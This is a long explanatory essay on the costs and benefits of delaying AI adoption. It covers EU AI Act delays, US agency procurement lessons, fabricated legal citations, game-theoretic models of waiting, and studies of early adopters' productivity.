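Buyers often miss that fall in price because they want the newest version. Officials who run a chatbot service for US agencies said they need to test whether new versions justify "their often much higher prices", according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Army rejected one proposal for AI targeting software in its infantry vehicles that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. Waiting makes an old model cheap, but it may do little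 to lower the cost of the system an institution finally buys, and staff will still need time to check its work.

A late buyer also needs a way to measure how much safer the new tool is. Officials at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

### The European rules that moved

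Koh and Sanguanmoo list time to write laws as one benefit of going slowly. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a test of that idea because it set the start date for each group of duties years ahead. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Institutions that use the systems must put competent people in charge, monitor them and keep their logs. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, so that looked like a sensible time for a bank to buy such a system.

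On July 27, 2026, six days before the duties were due to start, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new start date for stand-alone systems as December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems inside products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, have until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

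The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems mainly because the technical detail wasn't ready. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves European standards bodies to spell out how to meet them. A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the European Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Businesses were worried about the original August start date because there were too few standards and guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission had first proposed to start the duties when the standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so institutions can plan around a date but have no assurance that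 the standards will be ready by then.

An employer that had put off buying a CV-screening tool until August 2026 now has to wait another 16 months or buy without the legal protections it was waiting for. Waiting did spare applicants any harm the tool would have done in the meantime, and the employer can still buy a better tool than it could have in 2024. The number of employers, schools or banks that were in that position is unknown.

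Moving quickly also has a legal advantage. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission's proposal tied the exemption to the new start date, which gives suppliers more time to bring in systems that the duties won't cover.

Some rules did take effect on time. COBALT, a law firm, notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, and that the Commission published accompanying guidelines. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, that ban took effect on December 2, 2026, just over four months after the Omnibus itself. National Law Review warns organisations against treating the Omnibus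 as a broad pause. Lawmakers could deliver a narrow ban quickly, but the rules a cautious bank most wants, on how to use AI to judge borrowers, need far more technical detail.

An institution can follow the law before it applies. The text has been public since 2024, so any bank could have logged its system's decisions and put a trained person in charge of it, but it could not, on its own, buy a product that someone had checked against an agreed standard.

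### How much people learn from others' failures

One of the more careful measurements comes from heart surgery. In the late 1990s surgeons began to perform bypass operations on a beating heart instead of stopping it first, which demands more skill. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 Massachusetts surgeons through 6,516 of these operations between 1999 and 2009. It counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital. It related each patient's risk of death to the surgeon's own past successes and failures, and to those of colleagues performing the same operation at the same hospital. It adjusted for patients' age and illnesses, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and general progress over time.

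A surgeon's next patient had about 3.5% lower odds of dying for each earlier death among colleagues' patients, but about 19% higher odds for each earlier death among the surgeon's own patients. KC and colleagues' explanation is that surgeons tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient, but look for the mistake when a colleague fails. Surgeons also learned more from their own failures when more of their colleagues had failed.

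The finding on colleagues' failures is only weakly significant, with a probability between 5% and 10% that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong. Every surgeon in the data had already adopted the technique, so the study measures how people learn from others while practising themselves, which is different from learning by waiting. In 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of co-author Francesca Gino after concluding that there had been misconduct in four other papers, which she denies.

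The surgeons' colleagues worked in the same building, and nearness mattered for banks too. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other institutions had got into trouble. Other banks' trouble improved a bank's chances of survival more when it happened in the bank's own local market than when it happened elsewhere. Banks also gained more from others' near-failures than from their outright failures. This is a problem for institutions that hope to learn by watching, because one that narrowly avoids disaster usually has little reason to tell anybody.

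*Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience* (Kim, Kim and Miner, 2009) found that banks benefited from their own experience of success, or of recovery from trouble, only once that experience had passed a threshold.

Aviation has unusually good arrangements for sharing information about failures. Federal investigators publish their findings on crashes, and regulators can order every airline to fix a fault. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied accidents and incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997, measuring learning as a fall in an airline's later accident rate. Even in this industry, it reports learning from other airlines' experience only among generalist airlines, which also learned from general improvements in technology. Specialists learned from their own accidents, provided that those varied in kind.

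### Why lessons get lost

An institution can learn from another's failure only if someone discloses it, it resembles something the learner does, and word of it reaches a person who can act on it. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal studied the last condition and called it absorptive capacity, meaning a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows, which comes largely from doing related work itself. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may eventually be unable to tell which news matters.

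An institution learns less by waiting if nobody on its staff understands the technology. Suppose a hospital reads that an AI tool elsewhere missed several cases of blood poisoning. Without that expertise, it can't judge whether the fault lay in the model, the patient records or the way nurses responded to alerts, so it can't tell whether a tool it bought would fail in the same way.

Agencies can fail to share what they learn even within a single government. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the US Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. Federal agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, so later buyers had many earlier ones to learn from. But none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, because their policies did not require it. Officials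 said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it decided the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Officials kept no record of the lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. The Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images performed poorly at telling different types of dwelling apart. The agency didn't document that either, and renewed the contract for another year before retiring the system.

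The first contracts for the Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to find possible targets in images, had no clear requirements, so officials could not hold suppliers to account. They added performance measures to later contracts. Another agency could have copied those clauses if it had known about them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not choose its 13 cases to be representative. All four agencies accepted its recommendation to start collecting lessons, and Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

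### Invented court cases, three years on

Lawyers had a much better chance to learn. In June 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world covered the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the court's order was public, and any lawyer could avoid the same mistake by looking up each case before citing it. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalled expecting the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" and called that assumption naive.

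Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions dealing with material invented by AI had 2,334 entries by November 23, 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). From an October download, the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 4 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained that the problem had grown despite news stories, training sessions and pleas from judges, and that it "shows no sign of abating".

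Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 concerned people representing themselves, who rarely read the legal press and often can't afford the databases that lawyers use to check a case. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found that the lawyers were mostly in solo practice or small firms. They are less likely than lawyers at large firms to have a librarian or a training department to pass on a warning.

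Some lawyers may have thought the warning did not apply to them. A lawyer before another federal appeals court in April 2026 had used a research tool from Westlaw, a long-established legal publisher, and the court said the risk remains even with products from trusted suppliers. Others corrected only the errors they had been caught making. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief contained made-up quotations. The corrected version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

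The number of new decisions may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits mainly better AI models and tools. If that is right, the improvement came more from suppliers than from lawyers learning from *Mata*, and a lawyer who ignored every warning but started using AI late would have benefited too.

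It is too early to be sure of the decline, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 in late December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 figures from his latest total leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, about a third more than he had found by then. The count for the third quarter of 2026 would have to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's list of confirmed and suspected cases grew from 76 on September 3 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 on October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

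The database also can't give an error rate. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI and, with some exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed. Judges and opposing lawyers probably look harder for fakes than they did in 2023, which would raise the count even if lawyers had become more careful. AI use has also spread. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Errors per filing could therefore have fallen while the total rose, and Charlotin does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

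The database also doesn't record when each person began using AI. Some of those caught in 2026 may have been using it carelessly since 2023 without getting caught. Still, several hundred American lawyers made a mistake that their profession had known about for years and that seems unusually easy to learn from.

### Who reports AI failures

Most AI failures are documented much less thoroughly than those that lead to a court order. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation send roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year to a system run by NASA, many of them about mistakes that hurt nobody. AI has no reporting system on that scale. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on press reports, logged 233 incidents worldwide for 2024 across all industries and types of failure, according to Stanford's index. Charlotin has found about 1,400 decisions from 2026 on one kind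 of AI failure in one profession, mainly because courts publish their decisions.

Governments have begun to require reports of AI failures, but mostly not the kinds that a school or a bank would want to know about. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, under a rule aimed at catastrophes. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but that duty will have little effect until the postponed rules apply. For now, an institution that hopes to learn from others depends on newspapers, lawsuits and personal contacts.

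### If everybody waits for somebody else

Even perfect reporting doesn't help if no institution adopts first. For example, two hospitals might be considering an AI tool that will be on the market for two years. The tool has an even chance of preventing 10 injuries a year at any hospital that uses it. Otherwise, it causes 16 injuries there in the first year, after which the hospital notices and drops it.

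Suppose two hospitals can each use a tool for two years, and the tool is equally likely to prevent 10 injuries a year or cause 16. A hospital that starts at once can expect 3 extra injuries in the first year (0.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 10). In the second year it keeps the tool only if it is good, which prevents 5 injuries on average (0.5 × 10), for a net 2 prevented over both years. A hospital that waits while the other goes first has no extra injuries in the first year and can expect to prevent the same 5 in the second. If both wait, neither knows in the second year whether the tool is good. Starting then would still cause 3 extra injuries on average, with no later year to make up for them, so neither starts.

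| | Hospital B starts at once | Hospital B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A starts at once | A prevents 2, B prevents 2 | A prevents 2, B prevents 5 |
| Hospital A waits | A prevents 5, B prevents 2 | Neither prevents any |

Each hospital would rather start than have nobody start, but would much rather the other did. If they can't agree on who goes first, neither gains by changing its plan when each has a 40% chance of starting, because waiting is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same as starting. The chance that both wait is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance that nobody starts grows with more hospitals. With ten, each has about a 5.5% chance of starting and the chance that nobody does is 57%, although the ten would together prevent 47 injuries if just one went first.

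A more dangerous tool can prevent adoption altogether. If a bad tool caused 24 injuries instead of 16, a hospital that went first would have 2 more injuries than if it never adopted the tool, so neither hospital would try it. Yet if one did, the two together would have 3 fewer injuries than if neither did.

Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each hospital wants the information without having to produce it. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale analysed a version of it in 1994 for firms deciding when to invest. Firms in their model learn from how many others invest, whereas the hospitals learn from the results. Each firm has a reason to wait and watch, and sometimes investment stops altogether even though it would have been profitable. Beyond a certain number of firms, adding more doesn't make information arrive any faster.

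About a quarter of American firms already use general-purpose AI, so it has not lacked early adopters. A shortage is more likely in narrow uses with few possible users, such as a tool for one kind of court hearing, or wherever institutions of the same type all stop together. Anne Miner, one of the researchers who studied the banks, told UW–Madison that leaders of industry associations face a trade-off between helping every member adopt what looks like best practice and encouraging a variety of practices, some of which will fail. The variety protects the industry if the accepted practice turns out to be wrong.

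If the hospitals in the first example kept their results secret, neither would gain anything by waiting. Both would start at once, which would end the free-riding, but they would prevent 4 injuries between them instead of 7. Paying the hospital that goes first works better. With the more dangerous tool, the second hospital could give up 3 of the 5 it expects to gain, leaving the first ahead by 1 and itself ahead by 2. Hospitals seldom make such deals with each other, but a government or an insurer could cover early users' losses on condition that they publish what went wrong.

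## Does waiting leave an institution behind its rivals?

Each hospital in that example did best when the other one went first. Many executives believe the opposite about AI, that whoever adopts first wins. In their view, an early adopter learns how to use the technology, serves customers better or more cheaply, and spends the profits on extending its lead until latecomers can't catch up. The competing claim is that latecomers buy cheaper and better tools and copy whatever worked, as the newer French cotton mills did.

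Falling behind mainly hurts the institution itself. Customers who leave a slow bank for a faster one are usually better off, so the bank's loss does not harm the public as a wrong diagnosis does. But fear of falling behind is one of the main reasons institutions stop waiting, including those whose AI would be safer if they waited.

### When being first pays

In 1985 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied two firms that can each buy a new technology whose price falls over time. Jennifer Reinganum had already shown that if both firms commit to adoption dates in advance, they choose different dates and the earlier adopter earns more. Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms watch each other and change their plans. The firm due to go second would then rather go first, so it plans to adopt slightly before its rival, which then has the same reason to move earlier. Economists call this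 pre-emption, and with two firms it continues until adopting first is so expensive that the first adopter earns no more than the second.

In an illustrative example, each firm earns 10 a year while neither or both have the technology. If only one has it, that firm earns 20 and the other earns 7. The price starts at 200 and falls by about 22% a year, and both firms discount the future at 5% a year. The firm that is behind buys after about 12 years, when the 3 a year it would win back exceeds the saving from waiting for a lower price.

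| | First firm buys after | Price it pays | First firm's result | Second firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both commit to dates in advance | 7.2 years | 33 | +7 | −14 |
| Either can jump ahead | 2.6 years | 103 | −25 | −25 |

The results are in today's money and are measured against neither firm ever buying. The race brings the first purchase forward by more than four years. It leaves both firms worse off because, in this example, the technology only moves customers from one to the other. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if a lone adopter gains little, the two firms may adopt together much later.

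The second mover has the advantage when copying is cheap. Suppose the second firm can imitate the first one's set-up for a quarter of the price. It would then buy after 6.4 years, or as soon as the first firm had bought, if that was later. Whatever date the first firm chooses, its lead is too short to repay its costs, so neither buys. If the technology also helped customers, they would go without it for the same reason patients did when each hospital waited for the other.

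Whether waiting leaves an institution behind its rivals depends on whether customers stay with the firm that wins them, how fast the price of the technology falls, and how easily others can see and copy what works. Banking customers rarely switch, so a bank that has a better chatbot for a year or two may win few of them. A law firm that halves the cost of reviewing contracts can take work from its rivals within months, but those rivals can license the same software.

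Most firms rent AI models from the same few suppliers, which makes it hard to keep a lead based on the model alone. They can't rent the knowledge of how to fit it into their own work. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, built a model around that difference. Progress outside the firm comes to everyone, but a firm has to build its own capability. Faster progress makes waiting more attractive, relative to full adoption now, when

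k × P > ρ × (k + d)

Here k is the firm's present capability, d is what it would learn by running the system, P is the chance that adoption will be worthwhile later, and ρ is the share of future improvements that a system installed today could absorb without the firm paying to rebuild it. If k is 1, d is 0.2 and P is 90%, faster progress favours waiting only if ρ is below 75%. A subscription whose supplier swaps in each new model probably has a ρ close to 100%, so the prospect of better models is a poor reason to delay subscribing. A system built tightly around one model may have a much lower ρ.

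Tewari treats competition only as a fixed cost of delay, and notes that rivals can reduce the value of waiting. He works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but his conclusion that firms should often delay full commitment does not obviously serve his employer's interests.

### American factories that went early

The best record of early AI adopters comes from American manufacturing. The data on use end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they cover older kinds of AI, such as cameras that spot defective products. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau on two surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, and linked the answers to records of output, staff and profits.

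Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. In a comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

Their largest estimate is a loss of 44%. Well-run plants may adopt more AI, which would hide some of the damage, so the researchers looked for something that affected AI use but was unrelated to how well a plant was run. They chose managers' answers to a survey question about obstacles to AI. Plants whose managers did not list a lack of AI expertise used more AI. The 44% applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. Most of these plants were also behind on digitising their records, so they probably had little good data to train a system on.

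Even for that small group, the figure may be too large. It relies on lower productivity at plants whose managers saw no shortage of expertise, and overconfident managers could produce the same pattern without AI. McElheran and her co-authors tested this in two groups of plants where managers' answers about expertise did not predict AI use, those making custom products in small batches and those belonging to single-plant firms. The answers did not predict lower productivity there either, which counts against the overconfidence explanation. All three methods estimate a loss, and the smaller estimates seem a better guide for a typical plant.

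Among firms still operating in 2021, those that had used more AI by 2017 grew faster in sales, jobs and output per worker. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment over those four years, while manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs.

Young plants did best, and one standard deviation more AI use among them was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker. Much of the initial loss came from plants at least 25 years old, and the researchers attribute roughly half of those plants' loss to dropped management routines. Older plants that adopted AI stopped reviewing performance figures with frontline workers, and fewer of their staff knew the production targets. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less at the start, probably because they had more sales to spread the cost over. Firms that competed on low prices did not have this advantage.

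These figures don't show a lead that latecomers can't close. A plant that loses 2% and then outgrows the others by 2% has only caught up with them. McElheran and colleagues don't know the exact year in which each plant adopted AI, so they can't say when, or whether, the average adopter came out ahead. The growth figures also leave out early adopters that had closed by 2021. They compare adopters with non-adopters, not early adopters with late ones after the same number of years of use. A plant that installed the cameras in 2021 may have had a smaller loss than one that did so in 2016, since the cameras had improved and more engineers knew how to set them up.

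One result supports waiting, at least inside a large company. Plants that did not use AI, but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere, had about 40% higher output per worker, estimated by the same method as the 44% loss. The exact size of the gain is doubtful, but a plant can benefit from its sister plants' experience more easily than from a competitor's.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, so selection is less of a problem here than in most studies of AI.

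### Generative AI so far

So far there is little sign that firms that adopted generative AI early are far ahead of those that waited. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the following three years, and American executives expected 2.25%. If they are right, the average firm that goes without AI for those three years will give up roughly a year's ordinary productivity growth. That loss matters, but most firms could survive it. The forecasts may be too low, since AI has improved a great deal since the survey, and for some firms the effect will be far larger than the average.

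According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of American firms using AI around the end of 2025 had it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Firms that used it more widely performed better commercially, but the performance may have come first, since a firm that is doing well has more money and staff to spare for extending its use of AI.

Early adopters of AI may find a lead hard to keep, because latecomers can quickly buy the same subscriptions. In a survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), adoption at most firms consisted mainly of subscriptions, and the typical firm had bought little new equipment because of AI. With electrification, by contrast, a factory might have to put up a new building. However, the researchers think that revenue from AI is arriving late, in which case early adopters' gains would not show up in surveys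 yet.

Some hedge funds already seem to have gained from adopting generative AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) compares changes in returns at funds that adopted it after ChatGPT's launch with changes at funds that did not. The adopters earned 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points a year more, after allowing for risk. Comparing changes removes lasting differences between the two groups, but not differences that appeared at the same time as adoption. The gains came from the funds' own AI specialists and from ChatGPT's ability to analyse news about individual companies. Smaller, younger and less active hedge funds had no significant gains, and neither did other kinds of investment companies.

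Trading fits the pre-emption model better than most businesses do, because a fund that acts first on a piece of news profits largely at the expense of slower ones. Even in trading, funds needed people who knew how to use the tool, and young firms did worst, whereas in manufacturing they did best. Hedge funds that buy ChatGPT later may therefore stay behind unless they also hire specialists, but a small fund that bought it on the first day would have needed specialists too.

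Data from AI suppliers can show whether individuals get better with practice. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, reported in March that longer-term users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often. In a sample of more than a million conversations, people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder reported that the advantage was about 4 percentage points after adjusting for task, model, purpose and country.

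A four-point lead is small, and a newcomer might gain as much within a year. Part of the lead may also come from who stays, since people who get poor results in their first month often stop using a product, and those who remain after six months include more of the people it suits. Anthropic had Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded, and because the company sells subscriptions, it benefits from the idea that customers should start early. Practice probably does help, since someone who has used these tools for a year knows better which tasks the tools get wrong. But the data track individual users rather than organisations, and an institution that adopts late can hire people who learned elsewhere.

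### Leaders and laggards

Consultancies report much larger gaps. In *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025), Boston Consulting Group (BCG) sorted about 1,250 companies by how advanced they were in AI. The top 5% had 1.7 times the revenue growth of the laggards and 3.6 times the shareholder return over three years. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if such gaps worry executives.

AI adopters can grow faster than other companies even if AI caused none of the gap. Suppose AI has no effect on growth, and take 100 strong companies that grow by 10% a year and 100 weak ones that grow by 4%. If 60 of the strong companies and 20 of the weak ones adopt AI, the adopters grow by 8.5% on average and the others by 6%. A consultant who surveyed them would report that AI adopters grow about 1.4 times as fast. Chatterji and colleagues found that stronger companies were in fact more likely to buy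 ChatGPT Enterprise. Three-year shareholder return is an especially poor measure of AI's effect, because technology companies are often ahead in AI and their shares rose during the AI boom for reasons other than their own use of it.

The surveys also mix different technologies. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) point out that the BCG, Deloitte and McKinsey surveys asked about AI in general, including older machine learning. Where BCG separated the types, most of the applications that companies named were predictive rather than generative. Most companies in these surveys reported no value yet. In a survey about generative AI by the Wharton School and a marketing consultancy, 74% of respondents reported a positive return, though executives are not neutral judges of the return on tools they chose.

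A waiting firm can't learn much from any of these gaps about what would happen if it adopted AI. It would need to know how similar firms fared after adopting AI, including those that later abandoned it.

### Have firms been waiting on purpose?

Some large companies may have responded to ChatGPT by holding back. *Awaiting the Prompt?*, a 2026 working paper by Priyank Gandhi and four co-authors, found that firms where generative AI could do more of the workers' tasks cut investment after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. According to Tewari, the researchers think firms did not know what adopting the technology would cost or achieve, so waiting became more valuable and firms postponed spending they could not easily undo.

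A companion paper on the bond market, *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (2026), gives some support to the idea that uncertainty rose. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, more exposed firms paid almost 0.08 percentage points more to borrow for each standard deviation of exposure, although other researchers had found that the same kinds of firms rose in value on the stock market. Gandhi and his co-authors explain that ChatGPT gave these firms a chance to reorganise work around AI, with unknown costs and unknown odds of success. A wider range of outcomes mostly means a greater risk of loss for lenders, because they get back only what they are owed, while shareholders' gains have no limit if the reorganisation goes well. Investors were also paying more for stock options that insure against large falls in exposed firms.

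Firms may have cut investment for reasons other than waiting. Higher borrowing costs could discourage spending, though an extra 0.08 percentage points adds only $800,000 a year in interest on $1 billion of debt, probably too little to matter much. A firm that expects to need fewer office staff may also need fewer offices. A firm could even have cut investment while adopting AI quickly, because a chatbot subscription hardly counts as investment in its accounts. The result is consistent with waiting, but it doesn't identify which firms held back from AI.

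By late 2025 exposure to AI seems to have had the opposite effect. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) follows firms after the release of Claude Code 2.0, an AI agent that writes software. Capital spending grew roughly ten percentage points more for each standard deviation of exposure, while research spending showed no clear difference after controlling for other firm characteristics. The two studies measure exposure differently, and some of the later spending may have gone to building AI data centres. Still, the option to wait should lose value as uncertainty fades, and firms that had been waiting would then start to spend.

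### What firms do when they learn they are behind

If executives saw AI as a race, they should adopt it faster after learning that their competitors were further ahead than they had thought. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) describes an Italian experiment that tested this. Firms that learned the true figures for their competitors planned to use more robots by 2027, but their plans for AI hardly changed.

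The researchers suggest several reasons, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. About half the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, so there was less room for an increase. Robots are also well established in Italian factories, so a firm that hears its competitors use many of them can be fairly sure that they are worth using. News that a competitor has adopted AI is much weaker evidence, because the competitor may only be experimenting.

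A firm can respond to such news because it fears losing customers or because it takes other firms' adoption as a sign that the technology works. Results from markets with few competitors suggest that both reasons play a part, though the researchers could not separate them. A firm that acts for the second reason has learned by waiting, as the theory recommends, rather than joined a race.

The experiment measured firms' plans, and the researchers did not go back to see what the firms did, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They propose that governments tell firms how many of their peers have adopted a technology, as a cheap addition to subsidies. That would help firms that are late because they are misinformed. It might also hurry firms that had a good reason to wait, since an adoption figure doesn't show how many competitors regret buying the tool.

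### Institutions with no rivals

Courts do not lose litigants to faster courts, and taxpayers cannot switch to a more modern tax office. Most public hospitals and state schools are in a similar position, although patients and parents sometimes have a choice. Private universities and clinics compete much as firms do. An institution without rivals has no market to capture, so it has no reason to hurry to pre-empt competitors. If it adopts too late, the people it serves bear the consequences.

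Suppose a court receives and closes 10,000 cases a year and has a backlog of 5,000, so a new case waits about six months. If an AI tool let it close 4% more cases, adopting the tool now would cut the backlog to 4,200 in two years. If the court waited two years to adopt it, the backlog would still be 5,000, and people filing cases then would wait about four weeks longer. That difference would last for more than twelve years, until early adoption would have cleared the backlog. Comparisons of market share don't measure this kind of loss. The 4% is an assumption, though, and errors caused by the tool could easily outweigh the benefit of a four-week shorter wait.

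Capacity is sometimes easier to measure. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A screening service that needs the equivalent of ten full-time readers would free more than four of them each year. If it postpones the change for two years, it loses about nine years of a radiologist's work, which buying a better tool later can't recover. In a country with too few radiologists, the delay means other patients wait longer for their scans.

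An institution without rivals may still face people who use AI against it or to make more demands on it. If lawyers and people representing themselves filed 4% more cases because AI made it easier, the backlog of the court above would grow from 5,000 to 5,800 in two years, even if the court itself changed nothing. A tax office faces fraudsters who can now produce convincing fake invoices in bulk. Public bodies also compete for staff, and an engineer or a young doctor who wants to work with modern tools can go elsewhere.

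A court loses nothing by telling another court about a good way to use AI, whereas a bank has good reason to keep one secret from other banks. Public bodies should therefore learn more by waiting than firms do, provided that somebody writes the lessons down. The four US agencies that GAO examined had not done this.

Public bodies also lack a warning that firms get. A firm that waits too long to adopt AI loses customers, and its managers have to respond. A slow court keeps all its cases, and the people who wait longest for a ruling have no way of knowing that a different decision about software would have shortened the wait. Without rivals, a public body can take the time to adopt AI carefully, but it can also put off the decision for years without anyone asking what harm the delay has done.

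## Have institutions that held back from generative AI avoided harm?

A public body can delay adopting AI for years without having to justify the delay, and some researchers think this may make the people it serves safer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI's benefits and risks mostly appear when organisations use it, not when developers build it. If so, slow adoption gives people time to find faults before many others depend on the system.

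### Why slow uptake might protect people

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations gradually change their jobs and rules to fit. They call the obstacles that slow each stage speed limits, a term that covers more than the caps Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Regulators enforce some of these limits, as the FDA does for medical devices, while others are the time that people and organisations need to change their habits. The limits are strictest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what a person will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas. Safety was a major reason, because testers find it harder to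 foresee every situation in which a more complicated model might fail.

One example of waiting avoiding harm involves a tool that was not generative AI. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, built it to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its test results partly reflected the doctors' own judgment. Epic revised it in 2022 to rely less on such prescriptions. A hospital that had waited avoided the false alarms and could then buy a version with less of that fault.

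Of the self-driving car companies that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, Waymo expanded conservatively and has the best safety results. Cruise moved faster, had worse results and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think caution helped Waymo win. It may have, but Waymo also started earlier, with Google's money, and four or five companies are a small sample. Social media companies, by contrast, competed to recommend more and more content, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a product. A pupil learning less because of a chatbot is similarly hard to trace, while a chatbot misquoting a refund policy is easier to trace, as a car crash is.

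The main critics belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts rapid AI progress. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful. A hospital's managers may spend months choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors type cases into ChatGPT. The critics cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They also point out that people often use these tools against company policy, and that nobody would have done so with the crime-prediction formulas of the 2010s.

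Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, citing an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently used different questions, and AI use has probably grown a good deal since then.

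Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different harms. A careful hospital protects its patients from its own mistakes with AI, however reckless other hospitals are. But it can't protect itself from its staff's private use of AI or from criminals who use it, and those harms depend mostly on the most aggressive users.

Other critics object to the word "normal" itself. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical work but argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology. Watters (2026) takes the opposite side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, and would rather refuse AI in education than adopt it slowly.

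### Wrong answers from chatbots

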